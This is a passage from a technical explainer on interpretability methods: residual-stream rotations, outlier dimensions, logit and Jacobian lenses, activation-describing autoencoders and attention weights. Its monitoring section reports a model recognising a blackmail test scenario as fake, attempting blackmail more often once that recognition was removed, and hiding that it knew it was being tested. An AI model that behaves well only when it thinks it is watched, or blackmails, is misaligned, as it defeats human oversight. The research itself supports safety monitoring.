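Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Write a block as $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, and replace

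$$x \to Qx, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}}$$

Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, the new input weights undo the rotation, $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, and the block computes the same hidden values as before. Its new output is $QF(x)$, and the stream becomes

$$Qx + QF(x) = Q\,(x + F(x))$$

The new stream is a rotated copy of the old one. The same argument applies to every later layer, and the unembedding undoes the rotation, so the logits do not change.

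A rotation doesn't change the normalization scale $r$, because the vector keeps its length, but the learned weights $g$ act on each coordinate separately. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can first absorb $g$ into the next block's input weights. LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so a LayerNorm model has to be rewritten in RMSNorm form first. *QuaRot* (2024) applies such rotations to trained models so that their activations have no extreme coordinates and each value fits into four bits.

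Rotating the small example by 45 degrees turns the stream from (7, 1) into (4.24, 5.66) and the "Paris" minus "Rome" direction from (1, −0.5) into (1.06, 0.35). The dot product is still 6.5, but the two coordinates now contribute 4.5 and 2.0 instead of 7 and −0.5. The contributions of the embedding, the attention block and the MLP do not change.

Separate training runs seem to end up with different axes. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an SAE trained on one copy of a small model fails completely on another copy trained from a different random seed. After a single fitted rotation, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in Pythia-70m. The features' firing patterns still matched only partly, so the copies differ by more than a rotation. The paper's tests did not include models above ten billion weights.

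### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues asked why such extremes would line up with single coordinates. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all of them. In a stream of width 1,280, a feature of magnitude 100 would add only about 3 to a typical coordinate.

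They studied a model of that width with 200 million weights, and called any value with an absolute value above 6 an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier in a batch of 131,072 tokens.

Since the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extremes:

$$\text{Kurt} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu)^2]\big)^2}$$

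The average here is over the coordinates of one activation vector. If 99 coordinates are split about evenly between 1 and −1 and one is 10, the kurtosis is about 25. Without a privileged basis, the expected kurtosis is 3, because each feature would point in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3, and sums of such draws are also normal. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations.

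They then tested two possible causes. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, so they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned weight for the whole vector. This model performed equally well and, if anything, had more extreme outliers.

The other possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help a model to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. The researchers first rotated a trained model. On average its prediction error rose, but by less than the usual difference between two training runs. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each point. Both learned as well as the original and had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream.

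In the model with the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks used. With separate rotations, only small traces were left. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers compute in the same coordinates, and the model can work well without them.

This left the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If the gradient on the first step is (3, 4), Adam moves both weights by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), it moves straight along the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves in proportion to the gradient, takes the same step in either case. Elhage and colleagues called Adam the most likely remaining cause but had not trained a model without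 it.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran that test on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's calculation, and rotates the step back. In some of their models, they added 1 to the denominator of the attention weights so that a head can give every token a weight near zero.

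| Optimizer | Learned normalization weights | Modified attention | Mean kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per vector | yes | 140 |
| SGD with momentum | one per vector | yes | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | one per vector | yes | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one per vector | yes | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | yes | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | one per vector | no | 323 |

The first four rows are evidence that Adam helps cause the outliers. The SGD models had to train eight times longer, but the OrthoAdam models predicted as well as the Adam models after the same number of steps. The last two rows show that Adam is not the only cause. The outliers return when each coordinate has its own normalization weight, as in Llama models. They also return with ordinary attention, although in GPT-2-style models they are then mostly at the first token and count as massive activations. In a small Llama-style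 model, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis after the first token unchanged at 170. It fell to 6.9 only when the researchers also changed the attention formula.

These results are compatible with the 2023 experiment on LayerNorm, which removed the per-coordinate weights but kept Adam. That experiment shows that outliers can form without those weights, but not that the weights are harmless.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much the same at 1.4 billion weights in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a normal distribution scores 0. Their Adam model scored 1,819, and a model trained entirely with Muon, an optimizer that does not rescale weights one by one, still scored 361. The version that scored 0.04 combined Muon with a single normalization weight and an extra learned matrix next to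 the embeddings, and it still used Adam for the embeddings themselves. The residual connection may also matter. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), a model trained with KL Shampoo, another alternative to Adam, had an excess kurtosis of 39.5, while a matched model without a residual stream had 0.02. Adam is probably a major cause of the outliers in ordinary models, but replacing it does not reliably remove them.

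### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Kaul and colleagues suspected that outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer and represent nothing about the text, partly because the same coordinates are extreme for every input. However, a constant value can be useful in the last layer.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose median size is in the top 1% of all activations in its layer. The last layer of Llama 3 8B has 12 of them, out of 4,096. Setting those 12 to zero reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%, while setting 12 random coordinates to zero had almost no effect. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also increased the number of different tokens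 the model predicted from 8,034 to 12,030.

When the researchers kept only the 12 outlier dimensions and set everything else to zero, Llama was right 1.2% of the time. It mostly predicted "in", "and", commas and opening brackets. The outlier dimensions thus raise the logits of very common tokens, even where a common token would be wrong. When Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", its 36 outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as when "the" is the right answer. The other 5,084 coordinates add enough to the logit of "States" to outweigh this.

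Five of the eight models followed this pattern. Removing the outlier dimensions hardly changed accuracy in OPT-13B and Gemma 9B. In Stable LM 12B it seriously reduced accuracy, but without any clear link to common words. The finding also doesn't explain what outliers in earlier layers do, because most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in those layers. Macocco and colleagues distinguish both kinds of outlier from massive activations, which occur only at particular tokens.

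### What one recording of the stream leaves out

A recording of the residual stream at a single point gives the total so far, but not the terms that were added. The vector (7, 1) could have come from the three terms in the table, or from an embedding of (7, 1) and two blocks that added nothing. The difference between recordings made before and after a block is what that block added. But this difference doesn't separate the contributions of an attention block's heads, which requires the head outputs or the mixed values.

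The recording also doesn't show whether any later block uses a given component. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested multiplying the output matrix of an earlier block by the input matrix of a later one. The product, which they call virtual weights, measures how much the later block can read of what the earlier one writes. For example, a later neuron with input weights (1, −6) gets zero from the attention output (6, 1), even though this is the largest term in the stream. With the same recorded stream, a neuron with input weights (1, 0) gets 6 from that output before normalization.

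Virtual weights describe what a block could read, regardless of the text. How the block responds to a particular text also depends on the other terms in the stream, the normalization scale and the block's nonlinear steps. A block that responds to a component may be removing it, as the six heads in GELU-4L did.

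## Reading the residual stream as words

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every vocabulary entry. The stream has the same width in every layer, so a researcher can apply this matrix to a vector from a middle layer and get a ranked list of words. How much the list reveals depends on whether the middle layers store information in the same form as the last layer.

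### The logit lens

The simplest method assumes that they do. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 and called it the logit lens:

$$\text{logits}_t^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\text{RMSNorm}\big(x_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This is the model's own output formula, with the stream after layer $\ell$ in place of the final stream. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the stream was (8, 0) before the MLP added its output, which gives "Paris" a lead of 1.41 over "Rome". The final lead was 1.3. The logit lens therefore amounts to adding up the direct logit contributions of the blocks so far, except that it uses the scale of the mid-layer vector.

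The logit lens needs no training, but it fails where later layers move information from one direction to another. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" along (1, 0), and a later block reads that direction and writes along (0, 1), the unembedding direction for "spider". At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of zero, although the information is there.

### Fitting a map, or measuring an effect

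The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows for such translation by giving each layer its own learned matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_t^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\text{RMSNorm}\big(A_\ell\,x_t^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore gives the best estimate of the model's final prediction that a map of this form can provide.

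The Jacobian lens also uses one matrix per layer but gets it by measuring cause and effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, define the matrix as

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final stream at position $t'$ per unit of change in one coordinate of the mid-layer stream at position $t$. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts resembling pretraining text, and over the current position and all later ones. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, the average would have about 17 million entries per layer. The reading is then

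$$\text{logits}_t^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\text{RMSNorm}\big(J_\ell\,x_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

and it answers a different question: which words would a little more of this vector make likelier, now or later in the text, averaged over many contexts? If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The averaging is important because a derivative from a single prompt also reflects the particular use the model makes of a concept there.

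A made-up example shows how the fitted map and the averaged map can disagree. Let $s$ be the amount of "spider" in a mid-layer vector. The final score for "spider" equals $s$, and one later neuron adds $\max(0,\,3(s-1))$ to the score for "eight". Of a hundred texts, 98 have $s = 0$ and two have $s = 2$. A line fitted to the "eight" scores runs from 0 at $s = 0$ to 3 at $s = 2$, so at $s = 2$ the fitted map gives "eight" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 2. The derivative of the "eight" score with respect to $s$ is 0 in 98 texts and 3 in the other two, which averages to 0.06. At $s = 2$, the averaged map therefore gives "spider" a score of 2 and "eight" a score of 0.12. The fitted map correctly predicts the model's output, but the neuron that produces "eight" has not yet run at this layer.

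Gurnee and colleagues saw this difference on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. The tuned lens tended to show the output instead of that step, and they found it less useful than even the logit lens. The logit lens captured much of what the Jacobian lens did, but less reliably in earlier layers. The two agreed closely in the last several layers.

### What appears at which depth

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They recorded 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth, from 0 to 100.

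In roughly the first third of the model, the readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about depth 38 to 92, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the reading switched to "edly", the token the model was about to produce.

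Opus 4.5 received "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and answered 49. In the readings, 21 reached first place at around depth 71, 42 about eight points later, and 49 only in the final layers, which is the order in which the calculation has to produce them.

The early noise could mean that the first third of the model contains nothing of this kind, or that the lens cannot read it there. To look for a change at depth 38 without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in 40 sentences for 16 pairs of countries. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From around depth 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. Something seems to change at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold concepts in a form that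 the lens cannot read.

### Swapping one word for another

A word in a reading could be a by-product that no later block uses. The researchers tested this by exchanging one concept for another in the middle of the computation. Each vocabulary entry has a lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. With the lens vectors of two words as the columns of a matrix $V$, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}x, \qquad x \leftarrow x + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

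where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amounts of the two vectors in the stream, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If the vectors lie along the first two axes, the swap turns (3, 0.5, 7) into (0.5, 3, 7).

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

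Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17 points earlier than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has the number. If the intermediate swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The lens vectors were still chosen for their effect on the model's words, and some other direction might carry a concept equally well. To get a vector for each concept without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split each concept vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

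They tested both parts on prompts that asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. A swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In a second experiment, they did the same with 90 two-step questions, but the new answer had to rank first. The lens part here combined 25 lens vectors and accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

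| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the measured concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens amounts held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the remainder's small effect came from later layers turning it back into lens vectors. In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size, so the 59% and the 5% compare effectiveness per unit of length. The remainder is nearly four times as long as the lens part in the unmodified stream, but that extra length does not appear to make up the difference. In a related test, where the model had to report a concept that the researchers had added to the stream, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

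The naming result is not very surprising, since the method selects vectors that influence the model's output. The two-step result is stronger evidence about the computation, because there the swapped word is never part of the answer.

The model can also use a swapped-in word in several later computations. When "France" was replaced with "China" in the same way each time, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the model ranked the correct new answer first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small integers in some other way, or its directions for them do not match the lens vectors of the number tokens.

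The paper also compares these lens vectors with the "global workspace" that one theory associates with conscious access in the human brain, but takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

### Words the model does not use, and content without words

Some of the paper's experiments show that a reading can contain a word the model doesn't use for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author in it, continue the text, or find a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first two answers to "French" and Victor Hugo, but the model kept writing fluent Spanish and still found the French sentence inserted into the passage. The readings looked much the same in all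 four tasks, so only the swap showed which tasks depended on the word.

The readings can also omit information that the model has. When continuing a text with lines of roughly equal length, the model has to keep track of the number of characters to break each line in the right place. It broke the lines at about the right place, yet the readings contained no numbers, and swapping all the forties for the corresponding sixties did not change the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line, however, the model answered "46", numbers appeared in the readings at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The model must have had the count in both cases, so the absence of a word from the readings is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

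The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to produce next. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the range was widest. The removal barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a given text. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced the intermediate results inside the model.

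These word readings describe a small part of the stream. About 25 lens vectors are active at a typical position in the middle layers, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. There are far more lens vectors than coordinates, so an activation has no unique breakdown into words, and changing the fitting method or the number of vectors allowed can change the list.

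The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, and many don't. Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension to phrases and call the present lens approximate and incomplete. They also found that the next MLP amplified some SAE features more than it amplified the lens vectors, so those features may be closer to the directions the model uses.

### Open models, and a contrary result

The weights of the Claude models are not public, so outsiders have to test the method on other models. Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the paper publicly, and the reviewer and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used only 25 prompts of 128 tokens and left out the first four positions, where the vectors are unusually large. They found broadly similar phenomena. The small sample probably mattered little, since ten prompts worked nearly as well as a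 thousand in the paper's own comparisons.

For some prompts in Qwen, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. On those prompts, the swaps give little reason to think the model takes two steps.

The reviewer attributed most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens to the later positions in the average. When the average covered only one position, the Jacobian lens scored slightly better than the logit lens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model may already retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly come later, so a method that counts effects on later words has a better chance of finding it.

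Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared after ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that could have been prose. Subtracting their vectors made the model worse at recognizing the context. This preliminary result suggests that models also represent what they are about to work out, and that an English vocabulary may have no single token for this.

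In a separate test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. For 60 new prompts, the tester checked how high each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next word in each layer. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked it higher in all 11 layers, typically between 1st and 43rd, while the Jacobian lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens had the worse median rank in every layer but one, where the two were nearly equal, at 221 and 220. When checked, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when $J_\ell$ was the identity, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network.

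Much of the disagreement probably arises because this test measures how well a lens predicts the next word. A lens that shows "spider" where the model will output "8" scores poorly, even if "spider" is what a researcher wants to find. In Sonnet 4.5, too, the Jacobian lens almost never predicts the next token in the early layers and does so reliably only in the last few.

However, the tester also compared the two lenses on words up to five positions further ahead, which the Jacobian lens ought to handle better. It did worse again. In one layer of GPT-2 small, it gave those words log-probabilities about 8 to 9 lower than the logit lens did, which makes the probabilities thousands of times smaller. This is still not the task from the paper, because the next few words need not include the concept a model is working with, but it is close enough to count against the method on GPT-2.

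Noise in the average is another likely cause. Excluding the first 16 positions of each text improved the average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and excluding the first 32 improved it to 408. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations in each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also changes how the derivatives pass backwards through the model and filters out spurious words. According to this preliminary report, the new lens finds unspoken intermediates more reliably. The GPT-2 test was done before J++ and used the plain average.

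Increasing the data from 30 to 150 texts left the GPT-2 result essentially unchanged, so the choice of model may matter more. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and a network with only 124 million weights may do little multi-step reasoning for a lens to detect. A fairer test would use questions that the small model can answer and that have a known intermediate step. For now, the Jacobian lens looks useful for finding intermediate steps that large models don't write out, but it does not read every layer of every model better than the logit lens.

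The reviewer also expected some false positives and recommended using the lens to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. In an informal test on Qwen2.5-7B, another user tried to detect when the model was silently following a hint. A detector based on the lens scored 0.746 on new examples, while one based only on the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the user had set in advance, so the lens didn't clearly improve on reading the text. On control examples without hints, the lens detector stayed at chance level, so it wasn't detecting hidden behaviour where there was none.

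### Descriptions in sentences

A person reading a ranked list such as "fake, injection, false, prompt" has to work out how the words are related, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts a recorded vector into an early layer of the oracle, at a placeholder token, and adds a question in ordinary language, such as "What is the user's profession?" Training uses activations from texts for which the right answer is known. Researchers hope the oracle will also answer kinds of questions it was not trained on.

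Natural language autoencoders do without questions and correct answers. In the version from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one model, the verbalizer, turns a residual-stream vector $x$ into a text $z$. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the text and has to produce the vector again:

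$$x \;\longrightarrow\; z = \text{verbalizer}(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{x} = \text{reconstructor}(z)$$

Both begin as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning then trains them together to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The design resembles an SAE, but with a passage of text in place of the list of active dictionary entries. Text can express combinations and relations that a list of single tokens cannot.

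This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on in Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For example, the descriptions mentioned a user's gender or occupation where the context implied it. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so.

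A low reconstruction error shows that the text carries information about the vector, but not that every statement in the text is correct. Suppose a vector comes from a story about a nurse in Leeds, and the description mentions a nurse in Manchester. If the city has little effect on the vector, the reconstruction may be almost as good, and training will do little to discourage the mistake. The verbalizer is a language model, so it can easily fill such a gap with a plausible detail. An oracle has a similar problem. When asked about the user's profession, it may name one even if the vector contains no information about it.

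A description can also be true of the text but wrong about the computation. Given a vector that contains only "spider", the describing model could add from its own knowledge that the animal has eight legs. The original model may not have computed that number at that layer, or at all. A single lens vector does not have this problem, because a fixed matrix cannot add a further step of reasoning.

A simple way to check an oracle is to ask it the same question about an unrelated vector and see whether the answer changes. With an autoencoder, a researcher could alter one statement in the description, reconstruct the vector from both versions, and add the difference to the original model's stream. If the model uses what the statement describes, its behaviour should change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability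 techniques and changes to the prompt. They also tested the autoencoder on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, where investigators' conclusions can be compared with a known answer. Automated investigators with the autoencoder did better than those with the baseline tools, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

### From research tool to monitor

These methods are attractive for studying whether a model recognizes a test, because a model that does may behave better in it than elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings while the model was still processing the prompt. The researchers then removed the lens vectors of 28 such words and word fragments. With these removed, the model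 called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail 13 times in 180 runs, up from 0.

This suggests that recognizing the test contributed to the model's good behaviour, though the model still declined to blackmail anyone in the great majority of runs. The intervention may also have worked simply by changing the model's wording. Removing the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write the word, and the word's absence from the written reasoning can change the rest of the answer.

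Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities towards this kind of work over the past year, according to its December 2026 announcement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to fully explain the mechanisms inside neural networks, and now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As this trend continues, a monitor that reads only the text could miss more.

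Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on its models in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

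## Attention weights, queries and keys

The residual stream at "is" can contain information about France only if an attention head has brought it there. To find out where a head could have got its information, researchers usually look first at its attention weights, often shown as a heat map over the words of the text. The weights are computed from scores, and the scores from queries and keys, which researchers can use to answer different questions.

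### Scores and weights

The score for a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$ is $s_{t,j} = q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The softmax is the exponential formula that turns scores into weights. A score depends only on its own query and key, but a weight depends on the scores of all the positions the head can attend to, because the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose a head can attend to just three tokens:

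| Run | Scores for "France", "of", "capital" | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| 3 | 12, 11, 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

The only change in run 2 is a lower score for "France". The score for "of" is still 1, but its weight more than doubles, so someone who saw only the weights might think "of" had become more relevant.

Run 3 has the same weights as run 1 because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two weights gives the difference between their scores (the logarithm of 0.67/0.24 is about 1), but the scores themselves cannot be recovered from the weights. Large differences between scores are also hard to tell apart from the weights. With two tokens, scores of 5 and 0 give the first token a weight of 0.993, and scores of 10 and 0 give it 0.99995, which rounds to 1 in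 a 16-bit number.

### How position enters queries and keys

In GPT-2, the model adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the residual stream contains the position from the start. Llama models apply position only to queries and keys, by rotating them. Writing out the dot product gives

$$q_t \cdot k_j = \tilde{x}_t^\top W_Q^\top\, R_t^\top R_j\, W_K\, \tilde{x}_j = \tilde{x}_t^\top W_Q^\top\, R_{j-t}\, W_K\, \tilde{x}_j$$

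Rotating one vector by $t$ steps and the other by $j$ steps has the same effect on their dot product as rotating only one of them by the difference. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, but not on where the pair appears in the text.

For example, suppose a query and two keys each have two coordinates, equal to (1, 0) before rotation, and each position adds 30 degrees. The query is at position 5 and the keys are at positions 4 and 2. After rotation, the query is (−0.87, 0.5) and the keys are (−0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). The query's dot products with the keys, which were both 1 before rotation, are now 0.87 and 0. A real key in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 coordinates in 64 such pairs, which turn at different speeds, from about 57 degrees per position to almost zero.

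A key recorded before rotation can look quite different from the same key recorded after it. Recomputing the attention weights requires the rotated keys, but the unrotated ones are better for comparing what keys contain at different positions, since identical content gives identical vectors. If a researcher groups rotated keys by similarity, some groups may reflect only the tokens' positions.

Rotating queries and keys by position lets a head prefer nearby tokens almost regardless of what they are. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple components. One query component was needed on 96.7% of tokens and one key component on 99.8%, so they can't be detecting any particular kind of word. Their contribution to the attention score was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer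 ones. When the researchers removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. In the head most focused on the previous token, an average of about 60% of the attention went to that token, so the head could also serve other functions.

### What an attention pattern leaves out

The weights of one head at every position make up its attention pattern, which shows where the head's output may have come from. If the weight from "is" to "France" is zero, the head moved nothing directly from "France" to "is". A high weight doesn't show why the score was high or what the head moved, which depends on the value vectors.

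Researchers often use these weights to compare a model's correct and incorrect answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions that state a false claim and then ask whether the speaker believes or knows it. For each question, the researchers recorded attention from the last token of the prompt and added up the weights on the claim. In all ten models, the claim received a larger average share of attention when the model answered incorrectly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the claim.

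The correlation is fairly consistent, but it has several possible explanations. Attention to the false claim might cause the errors, or earlier layers might already have begun to favor a wrong answer and the extra attention might be a result.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers argued about how far such readings can go before large language models were common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made an argument with roughly these steps:

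1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered.
2. If they explain it, different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. In the models tested, neither is consistently true.
4. So attention weights in such models do not provide meaningful explanations.

The models were mainly BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then combined the resulting vectors into one, which the model used to make its prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, recognizing diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

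First, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that did not mix information between words before the attention layer. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the word "waste". The same problem arises in a transformer after the first layer.

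Jain and Wallace tested the second step by keeping the word vectors fixed and changing only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. But when a hospital note did indicate diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

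Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on agreement convincing but objected to the second step, in which Jain and Wallace replaced the model's attention weights with numbers chosen separately for each text. The original model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. A film review has 179 words on average and the prediction is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

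They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight hardly reduced performance, so altering the weights there says little about attention in general. They then tested whether the learned weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and combined its results using fixed weights from different sources. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms:

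| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anaemia type | Sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The weights in the last row come from complete models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original predictions while attending to different words. These mostly worked poorly in the simple network. On the anaemia task they worked as well as the original weights, but they were also more similar to the original weights there than on the other tasks.

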